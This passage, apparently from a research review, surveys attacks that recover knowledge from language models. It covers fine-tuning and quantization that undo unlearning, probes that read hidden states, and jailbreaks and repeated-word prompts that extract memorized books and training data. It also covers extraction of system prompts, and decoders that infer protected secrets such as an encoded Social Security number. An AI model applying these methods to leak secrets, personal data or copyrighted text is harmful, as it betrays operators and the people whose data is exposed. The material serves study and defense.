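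Fine-tuning on T recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on V for every method and all three sets. The original model received the same fine-tuning before the comparison, so the attack's general effect on test performance does not inflate the figure. On the historical dates, accuracy on V remained high after the attack even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25%.

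Two controls support this reading. In one, Deeb and Roger used invented names and random birthdays, which the model had never seen before they fine-tuned it on T. It then scored at most 31.2% on V, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so T taught it little about V. In the other, they taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so they knew the stored facts were intact. Unlearning cut accuracy from 98% to 35%, and the attack raised it back to 83%.

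However, when the model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning instead of pretraining, recovery was below 35% for gradient ascent with a retain term and for training on wrong answers, though still high for RMU. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so the attack recovered little for these two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts more superficially, which makes them easier to remove. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which fine-tune a model on invented facts and then remove them, may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is for pretraining data.

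Passing this test would not prove that a method deleted the facts. If the method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not uncover the facts in V. Failing the test is much more informative, because any facts in V that the model recovers must still have been in the network.

### Recovery by rounding the weights

An attacker may be able to recover unlearned knowledge without already having any of the forgotten facts, by quantizing the model. Quantization stores each weight less precisely so that a model needs less memory, and people routinely use it to run models on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), a model unlearned with a form of gradient ascent had 13% of its original knowledge of a set of books before quantization and about 89% afterward.

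*QUAIL* (2026) explains why quantization can undo unlearning. Quantization to N bits divides the range of the weights into 2^N intervals and gives every weight in an interval the same value. If weights run from −1 to 1, each 4-bit interval is 0.125 wide. Suppose unlearning moves a weight by 0.002. If the weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in its interval, it has a 1.6% chance of crossing into the next one. Otherwise, rounding gives it the value it would have had without unlearning. At 8 bits the chance of crossing is about 26%, so more of the change survives.

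Unlearning methods that aim to preserve a model's other abilities have a reason to make small changes to its weights, and the rounding in quantization erases small changes. Quantization gives the model no new text, so the model can't have recovered the knowledge by seeing it again.

Newer unlearning methods better resist recovery by rounding the model's weights. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits on either WMDP or MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books, though 4-bit rounding somewhat reduced the model's general ability. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding did not restore knowledge of the books but raised the score on questions about the news articles by 9.4 points, to 28.8.

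### Answers in the hidden states

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain how a model can also compute an answer internally without writing it. The last layer computes a score for every token from the final activations h, as Wh + b, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. If moving h in some direction raises every token's score by the same amount, the probabilities do not change. The activations can therefore encode the answer along that direction without affecting the output.

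Researchers looked for knowledge that remained in unlearned models by training a new output layer, or probe, on the activations at each layer. They trained each probe on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the rest. One of the questions was what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a party for Elton John. The model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a probe three layers below the top gave the correct year, 2005.

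The probes recovered substantial information on all three benchmarks tested. RMU had seemed to remove more knowledge than NPO, since the model scored lower on WMDP's multiple-choice questions after RMU (31.2% against 42.5%), but the probes recovered more after RMU. The simpler classifiers of 2024 did not reveal this because they only chose among given options, while the new probes generated written answers.

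This evidence is less conclusive than Deeb and Roger's. TOFU's forget set, for example, has 400 questions about only 20 authors, so what a probe learns about an author from the training questions may help it on the test questions.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) classifies forgetting by whether fine-tuning can reverse it and whether it damages the model's other knowledge. Ideal unlearning would be irreversible and leave everything else intact.

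Xu and colleagues found that forgetting after a single unlearning request was usually reversible and did limited damage elsewhere. In Yi-6B, an open model, gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model cut forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on how strongly it was trained. Brief fine-tuning brought accuracy back to about 77%. That fine-tuning used the forget set itself, so this result alone can't rule out that the model relearned the material from it. In other experiments, they fine-tuned on retained or unrelated text, and recovery was slower.

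Long series of unlearning requests with strong updates sometimes destroyed performance on both forgotten and retained material, and fine-tuning could not repair it. In other cases the whole model seemed to collapse, but fine-tuning restored it. Jailbreaks, quantization and worked examples in the prompt all failed to recover the information from these collapsed models, so an auditor who relied on those methods could have wrongly concluded that it was gone. Xu and colleagues found one case that looked both irreversible and well targeted, though they call it only "seemingly" irreversible.

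### Methods built to resist relearning

Several research groups have tried to explain why relearning is so easy and to design methods that make it harder. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each neuron, meaning each number in the activations, raised or lowered the probability of a forgotten answer. Common unlearning methods mainly strengthened the neurons that lowered that probability. They left much of the effect of the neurons that raised it, which successful erasure should weaken.

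Their method, SSIUU, penalizes the growth of this opposition. They used each method to unlearn facts about celebrities from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, then fine-tuned the model on 10% of those facts and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose from zero to 68% with gradient ascent, 53% with RMU, 18% with NPO and 15% with SSIUU. Fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary instructions also raised accuracy, to between 14% and 33% with the existing methods and 13% with SSIUU. On a Qwen model, SSIUU held accuracy to 5% when the attacker had 10% of the facts, but accuracy reached 29% when the attacker had 30%.

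NPO did well in that test but lost nearly all its effect under a stronger attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the held-out-facts test on Llama 3.1 8B, giving the attacker 80% of the facts and up to 100 passes through them.

Xiao and colleagues trace the weakness to the directions in which activations vary most across the forget set. Unlearning mostly changes the model along these directions, and fine-tuning on similar material easily reverses the change. In their simplified theory, the share of the change reversed along a direction with variance σ² after n training steps is about 1 − exp(−cσ²n), where c is a constant. When fine-tuning has reversed 99% of the change along one direction, it has reversed less than 5% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

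The MCU method removes the dominant directions from the unlearning loss, so training acts on the minor ones. It worked best with two existing techniques, MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of some network components away from their original values, and CIR filters common patterns out of the weight updates. The table gives accuracy on the withheld facts after unlearning and after the attack.

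| Method | WMDP-Cyber (57.6% originally) | WMDP-Bio (64.0% originally) | Historical years (68.4% originally) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 23.9% → 57.1% | 25.9% → 66.7% | 27.9% → 63.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

With all three techniques, the attacked model stayed within about seven points of guessing, and its general knowledge score barely changed. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack that fine-tuned the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on T, but accuracy on the withheld facts reached only 28.7% for cybersecurity and 28.0% for biology. This attack is more a demanding stress test than a realistic threat, because an attacker who had the original model would not need to attack the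 unlearned one.

These are the strongest results so far against relearning, but they come from small tests. The withheld set had only about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Xiao and colleagues also chose a key setting partly because it gave low accuracy after the attack, which favours their method. They did not test jailbreaks or quantization.

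Reisizadeh and colleagues tested their own defense, PARS, against a wider range of attacks. PARS trains the model against probes that read the forgotten material from its activations. It made exact text harder to restore, but much of the knowledge remained accessible. On MUSE's news articles, after 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set, the PARS model scored 26.8 for reproducing the text, compared with 41.3 for an earlier method designed to resist relearning and 56.3 for the model before unlearning. The gap between the two methods was much smaller on questions about the articles, where PARS scored 45.3 and the earlier method 50.1, compared with 63.7 before unlearning. PARS also did slightly better against computer-optimized jailbreaks.

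All these tests measure knowledge of facts, but a dangerous ability may not depend on any particular set of facts. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that a model could rebuild a forgotten chemical synthesis route from the harmless chemistry it still knows. They consider unlearning most promising for privacy, where the developer can identify the data to remove. The held-out-facts test can't show whether unlearning deleted an ability or only made it harder to reach, because the test requires dividing knowledge into parts that reveal nothing about one another. Deeb and Roger give programming as an example of a skill that is hard to divide this way.

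## How is memorized training text recovered from models trained not to recite it?

Memorized text is much easier to test for than a skill such as programming, because a researcher who has the original text can compare it with the model's reply word by word. Such comparisons show that several commercial models memorized long passages from copyrighted books, and that post-training stopped most of the recitation without erasing the text.

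### Why models memorize

Each time a passage appears in pretraining, the weight update makes each of its tokens slightly more likely given the ones before it. One appearance among trillions of tokens usually has little lasting effect. After hundreds of appearances, the model may predict nearly every token with almost complete certainty, and it can then reproduce the passage.

A passage may recur in training because many web pages copy it or because the developer trains on the same data several times. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that heavily duplicated passages were easier to extract, and that more passes through the data made more of it extractable. Possible remedies include removing duplicates before training and differential privacy, which limits each record's influence. But when the developers of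 Pythia, a family of open models, removed duplicates, the total amount of extractable text fell only slightly. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to a coarse removal method, which could miss, for example, a paragraph quoted on many otherwise different pages.

Larger models also memorize more. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of several models and searched for exact 50-token matches in nine terabytes of text, mostly from the web. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced about 628,000 different matching passages, and the 65-billion-parameter version produced 2.9 million. They estimate that verbatim training text takes up about a tenth of the capacity of GPT-Neo 6B, an open model.

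### The prefix–suffix test

In the standard test, researchers give a model the first half of a 100-token training passage, called the prefix, and see whether it produces the second half. The model usually takes the most likely token at each step. Researchers call text recovered this way *discoverable*, since the tester must already have it. Text is *extractable* if an attacker who doesn't have it can get the model to produce it.

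Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 6B both with the prefix–suffix test and by generating several hundred billion tokens from unrelated prompts. Of about 16,600 training passages, the prefix–suffix test found 5,010 that the model had memorized. The generated text contained 1,799 of those 5,010, a little over a third, and 618 that the test had missed. For a base model, the test therefore gives a fair estimate of what an attacker willing to generate a lot of text could extract, though it misses some passages.

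The test works much less well on an assistant. A base model continues whatever text it receives, but an assistant replies to it as a message. If the assistant doesn't complete the passage, it may never have memorized the text, or it may have memorized it but learned to reply instead.

### A chatbot that seemed not to leak

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, appeared to recite little training text by the usual measures. Nasr and colleagues sent it thousands of prompts made from short random strings, a method that had worked on base models. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it generated belonged to a 50-token passage copied from their text collection. The figure was at least 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that completes text instead of chatting, and 0.031% for the smallest model in the comparison, which had 1.3 billion parameters.

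The researchers then made the chat model stop behaving like an assistant by asking it to repeat one word endlessly. It repeated the word for a while, then began producing other text. Much of this was nonsense, but some came from the training data. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, their account for general readers, more than 5% of the output in the strongest version of the attack was copied verbatim. For $200, they extracted over 10,000 different passages, including paragraphs from novels and whole poems. The longest passage was more than 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained some that the model had memorized.

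The researchers then ran the standard test on the 1,000 longest passages they now knew the chat model had memorized. The chat model completed only 3.5% of them exactly, so the test alone would have missed nearly all of them. The instruct model completed 75%. OpenAI probably fine-tuned the two models on different data, so the text they shared most likely came from pretraining and remained in the chat model after fine-tuning.

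Nasr and colleagues also suggest why the repeated word had this effect. In pretraining, developers join documents end to end with a special marker between them, and the model learns to ignore everything before the marker. A long run of one token may act like this marker. In LLaMA 7B, the activations for a repeated token came to resemble those for the marker that begins a text. If the same happened in ChatGPT, the model would have ignored the conversation and written as if it were starting a new document.

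Later work linked this drift to the model's uncertainty, which researchers measure as entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it reaches about 11.5 when all of them are equally likely. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, found that a sustained rise in entropy came before the memorized text. They built an attack that searches for inputs with this effect, and it extracted more text than earlier methods. For models with post-training, they also used fine-tuning to weaken the assistant behaviour first.

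The researchers told OpenAI about the repeated-word attack on 30 August 2023, and the company blocked it, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. The block did not remove the memorized text from the model's weights. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models using two attacks that undo a model's post-training. One attack fine-tunes an assistant to continue raw text again.

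### Whole novels from commercial models

These attacks produced scattered passages that the attacker had not chosen, but Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover particular books. In August and September 2025, they tested four commercial models on 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the United States.

The researchers began by giving each model part of a book's opening and asking it to continue word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak that sends randomly altered versions of the instruction until one succeeds. If the reply contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the withheld part of the opening, they moved on to the rest of the book. From then on, they only asked the model to continue, without giving it any more of the original text.

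To score the result, they matched the output against the book, joined matching stretches separated by only a few words, and discarded anything shorter than 100 words. The score is m/|B|, where m is the number of matched words that remain and |B| is the length of the book. This measure is cautious because a near-exact match of 100 words is very unlikely to arise by chance, and text recited in the wrong order may not count. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

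| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking, because they tuned the settings separately for each model and mainly report the best run. They also chose most of the books because an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorized them heavily, so the results do not describe a typical book. Even for these books, most experiments recovered 10% or less. Claude was the exception, also reproducing over 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

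As a control, the researchers tried the same procedure on a novel published in July 2025, after the developers had collected the models' training data. None of the models could continue even its opening, which suggests that the long recitations came from memory.

GPT-4.1's low score partly reflects its refusals. The 4.0% amounts to about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue. But a refused request could succeed after a delay, and when the researchers restarted from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals, they could extract other memorized text. A low score under one procedure therefore doesn't show how much of the book the model has memorized.

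The researchers notified the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended. Newer models have since replaced all four systems, and these results may not hold for the newer models.

### Recovering books from plot summaries

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) recovered books without giving the models any opening text to continue. They cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize the plot of each. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn the summaries back into the excerpts. A company building a writing assistant might train a model on much the same task.

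The researchers tested the models on summaries of books they had left out of the fine-tuning, and drew 100 replies for each excerpt. The tests covered 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. They measured the share of a book's words that appeared in a matching run of at least five words in any reply, after removing phrases that the summary supplied.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 7.4% on average and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami alone, the three models averaged 48.5% on 51 books by other authors. The highest scores were around 85–90%, and the models sometimes reproduced more than 400 words in a row.

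Some of these matches could be coincidental, because a five-word run is short and 100 replies give many chances of a match. When Liu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models' output with unrelated books, the average score was 11.1%. In the Murakami experiment, about 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more words, or roughly 3% of an average book. The scores are not comparable with those of Ahmed and colleagues, who counted only passages of at least 100 words.

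For some popular books, though, GPT-4o reproduced much of the text, with runs of at least 50 words covering 69% of *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games*. Books with more ratings on Goodreads also tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.70), as expected if repetition on the web drives memorization.

### Why the controls point to suppression

The fine-tuning examples contained none of the tested books, so a model fine-tuned on Murakami, for example, could not have learned the sentences of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* from them. The text must have come from the prompt or from what the weights already held before fine-tuning. The held-out-facts test for unlearning follows the same logic.

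The prompts could have supplied some of the recited wording, because the summaries kept the characters' names and followed the order of the original sentences. Liu and colleagues checked whether summaries that shared more with the original excerpt led to longer recitations. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, every correlation was close to zero. The models also often recited text from parts of the book that the summary did not describe, so the summary is unlikely to have supplied that wording. These recitations made up 40% of GPT-4o's matching runs of more than 20 words, 21% of Gemini's and 14% of DeepSeek's.

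The most direct evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published both the base model and the assistant built from it. Liu and colleagues could therefore measure how much of the same books the model reproduced before post-training, after it, and after fine-tuning the assistant on Murakami.

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Share of a book matched in runs of five or more words |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
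| After post-training | 10.5–24.5% |
| After further fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7–80.3% |

The base model could recite as many as 2,680 words in a row. Recitation fell after post-training and recovered after fine-tuning on Murakami, even though the fine-tuning data did not contain the recited sentences. This makes much more sense if post-training left the text in the weights but made it unlikely to appear than if it erased the books. Two French novels followed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning used only English. The fine-tuned model did not reach the base model's highest score, so post-training may have damaged some of the text, or this method may have failed to recover it.

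In another control, Liu and colleagues tested whether learning to expand summaries is enough by fine-tuning models on machine-written stories in the same format and testing them on *The Handmaid's Tale*. The scores rose only slightly, with almost no long runs, which shows that fine-tuning followed by 100 replies per excerpt does not automatically produce a high score. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's.

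Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models saw in pretraining. Woolf's novels were almost certainly in that data, so fine-tuning on them rewards the model for recalling stored text, while a newly generated story gives it nothing to recall. This is plausible, but human novels also differ from machine-written stories in style, and the comparison used only one test book. Fine-tuning on human fiction published after the models' pretraining would better separate the effect of prior exposure from that of style. Refusals seem to depend less on the choice of fine-tuning data, since even an ordinary instruction-following dataset weakened them in earlier experiments.

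The three commercial models had memorized much the same text. Their scores on individual books were correlated at 0.90 or higher for each pair of models, which suggests that the companies trained on overlapping data. Liu and colleagues suspect that this data included complete pirated copies, since two well-known pirated collections together contain all but one of the 81 books. They also searched for the longest runs in two web collections totaling over eight trillion tokens. About 90% of the runs over 150 words had no exact match, but only 13% were missing when the search ignored punctuation and capitalization. Much of the text was therefore on the open web in a slightly different form, although the remaining runs are harder to explain that way.

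### Recovering post-training data

Models can also memorize text from post-training. Developers have reason to protect this data, because carefully chosen examples give a model much of its advantage over competitors. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied open models whose developers had published the data, so they could check the extracted text against it.

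Chat models use special markers to separate a user's turn from the assistant's, and developers typically introduce these markers in post-training. A model given only the marker that opens a user's turn tends to write a question and an answer like those it was trained on at that stage. Barbero and colleagues used this method to generate a million samples from OLMo 2 13B, then compared them with the 939,000 examples from one stage of its post-training.

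Comparing text character by character found very little memorized text. In one case, a generated mathematics problem matched a training example except for some of the wrong answer options and a few surrounding words, yet its similarity score was only 0.70, below the 0.9 that researchers usually require. Barbero and colleagues instead used an embedding model, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. They estimate that character-by-character comparison had missed at least 90% of the extractable data.

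A looser match is also weaker evidence of memorization, because a model that has learned to write typical school mathematics problems will sometimes produce one close to a real example. Even samples generated without the user's marker had an average similarity of 0.857 to the nearest training example, compared with 0.892 for samples generated with it.

The recovered data was still useful. Barbero and colleagues trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 of the generated samples, and it scored 60.5% on a general knowledge test, against 61.2% for a model trained on the original examples. It did worse at following precise instructions, scoring 50% against 66%. They also recovered exact questions from a model trained by reinforcement learning. This was surprising because that training rewards good answers and does not directly teach the model to repeat the questions.

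The developers of these models had published the data and had no reason to suppress it, so the experiments are stronger evidence of memorization than of failed suppression. The attack does not work directly on closed commercial models because the service adds the markers itself, so an attacker would have to imitate their effect.

### Why courts care how easily the text comes out

A model that recites a novel on request is more likely to replace a sale of the book than one that needs thousands of jailbreak attempts. In two American cases from 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, judges found that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Ahmed and colleagues point out that neither group of authors had shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Liu and colleagues argue that evidence of such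 reproduction could weaken a fair-use defence, because an earlier ruling in favour of Google's book search relied partly on the company's security measures. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by a music rights society, simple prompts had been enough to extract the text. The German court held that both the recited text and the memorized copy inside the model can infringe copyright, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. On 31 July 2026, a Munich court ruled for GEMA again, against the music generator Suno over six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court heard research on extraction and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an inexact copy of a work. Rath reports in *Klage der Gema* (2026) that Suno must pay damages. In 2025, however, Britain's High Court had found in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*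 that the company's image generator did not store its training data.

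## Can a model keep its system prompt and other secrets in its context?

The operator supplies a system prompt each time the model runs, and the prompt is useful only if it changes the model's replies. A novel stored in the model's weights, by contrast, is a by-product of training, and the model could do its job without it.

This limits how secret it can be. If the replies gave away nothing about the prompt, then for any two system prompts s and s′, every customer message u and every reply y,

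p(y|s, u) = p(y|s′, u).

A shop's bot that met this condition would give the same answers about refunds whether its instructions allowed 14 days or 30, so its prompt would be perfectly secret but useless. An operator can still hope to hide the prompt's exact wording and any value that doesn't need to affect the replies, such as a password. Attackers have recovered both, some by getting the model to repeat its context and others by inferring its contents from replies to harmless requests.

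### Getting a model to repeat its prompt

In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) gave five models known system prompts from three collections and tried three kinds of extraction request. They counted an extraction as successful if the reply was very close in meaning to the true prompt (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9). The best request recovered 87–99% of the prompts from GPT-4, depending on the collection. The best results against the newer GPT-4.1 ranged from 41% to 80%.

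Applications in public use also leak their prompts. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe, and concluded that 1,064 (89%) leaked their prompts. The rate on individual platforms ranged from 81% to 93.5%.

Every leaked prompt described how the application worked, in enough detail to help someone copy it. Only 2.9% contained developers' personal details, such as home addresses, and only 1.6% contained access secrets. One popular travel planner kept the key to its mapping service in the prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt also got the key. Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem a medium-severity vulnerability, and the other four platforms acknowledged the reports without rating them.

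### Telling a true prompt from an invented one

Yang and colleagues asked the developers they could reach to confirm the leaks. For the rest, they sent the same request ten times and counted a leak only if at least seven replies had consistent content and two researchers agreed after reading the logs. Consistency is weaker evidence than a developer's confirmation, which is conclusive.

*Just Ask* reports that its automated attacker succeeded against all 41 commercial models tested, 33 of them with a single request. Success meant an average similarity of at least 0.7 between repeated extractions, some made in the same way and some in different ways, which is weaker evidence than a match with the real prompt. Only 2% of the extractions were verbatim, and 29% gave detailed rules. Another 68% gave the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless, which a model could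 write from its training without any hidden prompt. Some replies were consistent but wrong. Eleven models named the wrong developer, and six of these never named the right one, whatever approach the attacker used.

When the true prompt was available, the extracted version was often close to it. A prompt extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the one that its developer, xAI, had published. Another, from part of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had a similarity of 0.94 to text that outsiders had recovered by decompiling the software. For OpenAI's Codex tool, the similarity was only 0.67.

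Similarity scores can mislead. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to open a user's calendar and summarize upcoming events. A version that told the agent to refuse each of these steps scored 84 out of 100 on word overlap, while a faithful version in a different format scored 27. Li, Lin and colleagues also found that an existing attack did worse as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to over 4,000, and when users could see only the final output. Their own attack, which rebuilds a prompt section by section, recovered more, so long prompts and limited visible output make extraction harder but don't prevent it.

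### Recovering a secret from harmless replies

An attacker may not need the model to repeat a secret to recover it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight proprietary models a random number of one, two, four or eight digits and told them never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. They first asked for the number directly, and no model disclosed it in 160 attempts, all with one- or two-digit secrets. They then asked for harmless things unrelated to the secret, such as a list of random numbers, a recipe or a quiz.

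To read the secret from the replies, the attacker trains a decoder, a smaller language model that predicts the secret from text. The attacker uses ordinary access to the same model, writes a similar confidentiality instruction and inserts numbers of their own choosing, so they know the right answer for every training example. They then collect replies y₁, …, y_k from the real target to requests u₁, …, u_k. In theory, the best guess is the value v that maximizes

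p(y₁|v, u₁) × p(y₂|v, u₂) × … × p(y_k|v, u_k),

which is the probability of getting those replies if the secret were v. The decoders approximate this one digit at a time.

The decoders recovered one-digit secrets every time for six of the eight models, and every two-digit test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the attacker chose each request based on the digits already recovered, the decoders recovered 82% of Opus's four-digit secrets exactly, compared with 44% when the requests were fixed. A guess at a four-digit secret would be right once in 10,000 attempts. For Gemini, fixed requests worked better, recovering 44% of four-digit secrets, compared with 23% when the attacker adapted each request. With eight-digit secrets, the best attack got 41% of individual digits right, compared with 10% by guessing.

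These are best cases, because Fairoze and colleagues report the most successful combination of request and decoder for each model. Lists and tables of numbers leaked the most. With two-digit secrets, creative writing and conversation leaked almost nothing. But when Opus held a one-digit secret while answering real users' questions, a decoder identified the digit 61% of the time, even after the researchers deleted every digit from the replies.

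Fairoze and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked secrets of one and two digits, but did not leak secrets of four or more digits above chance. The result for Grok 4.1 Fast is less clear, because they also report that decoders found the first digit of eight-digit secrets more than 30% of the time for every model except GPT-5.4 nano.

The attacker must know which model the target uses. They must also know how long the secret is, because each decoder predicts a fixed number of digits. The attack works only if the confidentiality instruction singles out the value, rather than telling the model to be discreet in general. Collecting the training data for the four-digit attack on Opus costs about $5,000, but the attacker can reuse the decoder against other applications that run on the same model.

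### Why protecting a number can give it away

Fairoze and colleagues propose that models leak a protected value by avoiding it. Suppose a model protecting a two-digit code never writes that code when asked for random two-digit numbers, and chooses evenly among the other 99. After 100 numbers, about 36 of the others will also be missing by chance. After 1,000, the expected number of others missing is 0.004, so the one value that never appears is almost certainly the code.

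The distortion must be broader than this. In the best attack on four-digit secrets, the first request asks for 100 numbers out of 10,000 possible values, so nearly all values would be missing from the reply anyway. Yet the attack recovers 82% of the secrets, so the decoder must correctly identify the first digit from that reply at least 82% of the time. The model therefore probably also changes how often it writes numbers that resemble the secret. Later requests ask only for numbers that begin with the digits already recovered, so the decoder has fewer values to check for a missing one.

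The researchers measure avoidance, which they call suppression, as

1 − P(secret) / P(uniform),

where P(secret) is how often the model writes the protected number among numbers of that length, and P(uniform) is how often it would do so if it chose evenly. If a model writes a two-digit secret once in every 400 numbers instead of once in 100, its suppression is 0.75. Across the eight models, suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean that the two put the models in the same order. The models that leaked little hardly avoided the secret at all. By this account, they kept it because they made less effort to hide it.

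Most of that correlation comes from the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Among three leaky models, it fell to 0.50, but three is too few for that to be evidence of a relationship. Opus suppressed its secret slightly less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more.

In one of two experiments that test the explanation more directly, Fairoze and colleagues put other numbers of the same length in the context. Decoders recovered the protected two-digit number from Gemini 3.1 Pro 54–62% of the time but did no better than chance on the others, so the number leaked because it was protected, not merely because it was in the context. In the same experiment, when the secret was one line in a personal memory file full of other numbers, exact recovery fell from 38% to 3% for Opus and from 49% to 1% for GPT-5.4.

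The other experiment varied the wording of the instruction. The decoder got 64% of Opus's digits right when the instruction was a long, emphatic confidentiality policy, but did no better than chance when it was a one-line request for privacy. GPT-5.4 was similar, while Gemini leaked heavily under every wording. The researchers trained each decoder only on their standard instruction, so one trained on the one-line request might have recovered more. Even so, Opus avoided the number much less under the one-line request, as the explanation predicts.

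Post-training seems to strengthen the effect. If a model's replies revealed nothing about a two-digit secret, the decoder's uncertainty about it would be 6.64 bits. For OLMo 3 32B, an open model, the uncertainty was 2.91 bits with the base model and 1.37 bits at the end of post-training. Post-training can't be the whole cause, because the base model already leaked a good deal.

### From numbers to personal data

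Many assistants keep notes about their users in the context. Fairoze and colleagues had Opus write routine texts with different subsets of 15 facts about one person in its context, and trained a decoder to tell which facts were there. It flagged 64% of the facts that were present, but also 32% of those that were absent. In one case, it detected from an email about work performance that the context mentioned books on adoption, though the email didn't mention them. A language model that looked for facts stated in the text flagged 8% of those present and 2.4% of those absent. When the researchers set the decoder to flag facts as sparingly, it found 14% of those present. The texts do leak information about the context, but the study used only one user profile, and the decoder raised far too many false alarms for reliable surveillance.

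Their last experiment is closer to a jailbreak, because the attacker tells the model to encode the secret. The target was a personal assistant with a random nine-digit US Social Security number in its files. Neither Opus nor Gemini revealed the number in about 350 direct requests each. When the attacker's message asked for the digits encoded as punctuation, the researchers recovered all nine in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini. Opus also wrote the number in plain text in 69 of its 70 trials.

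### Defenses made for prompts

The simplest defense is a line in the system prompt telling the model not to reveal it. Yang and colleagues found applications that leaked their prompts, and about 52% of these had such a line. Judging how much the line helps would also require knowing what share of the applications that didn't leak had one.

Instructing a model to protect its system prompt had mixed results in controlled tests. In *Just Ask*, a simple instruction lowered the average similarity between extracted and true prompts from 0.72 to 0.68 across four leading models, and a longer instruction that described known attacks lowered it to 0.59. Das and colleagues found that an added instruction cut successful extractions to zero on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 but left the rate at 65–75% on Gemma-2, an open model. Scoring probably explains part of the difference, because Das and colleagues counted only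 close matches, while *Just Ask* gave credit for partial paraphrases.

Yang and colleagues looked inside three open models to see why these instructions fail. A model's attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The researchers measured how attention divides between the defensive instruction and the attacker's message:

A_def / (A_def + A_adv),

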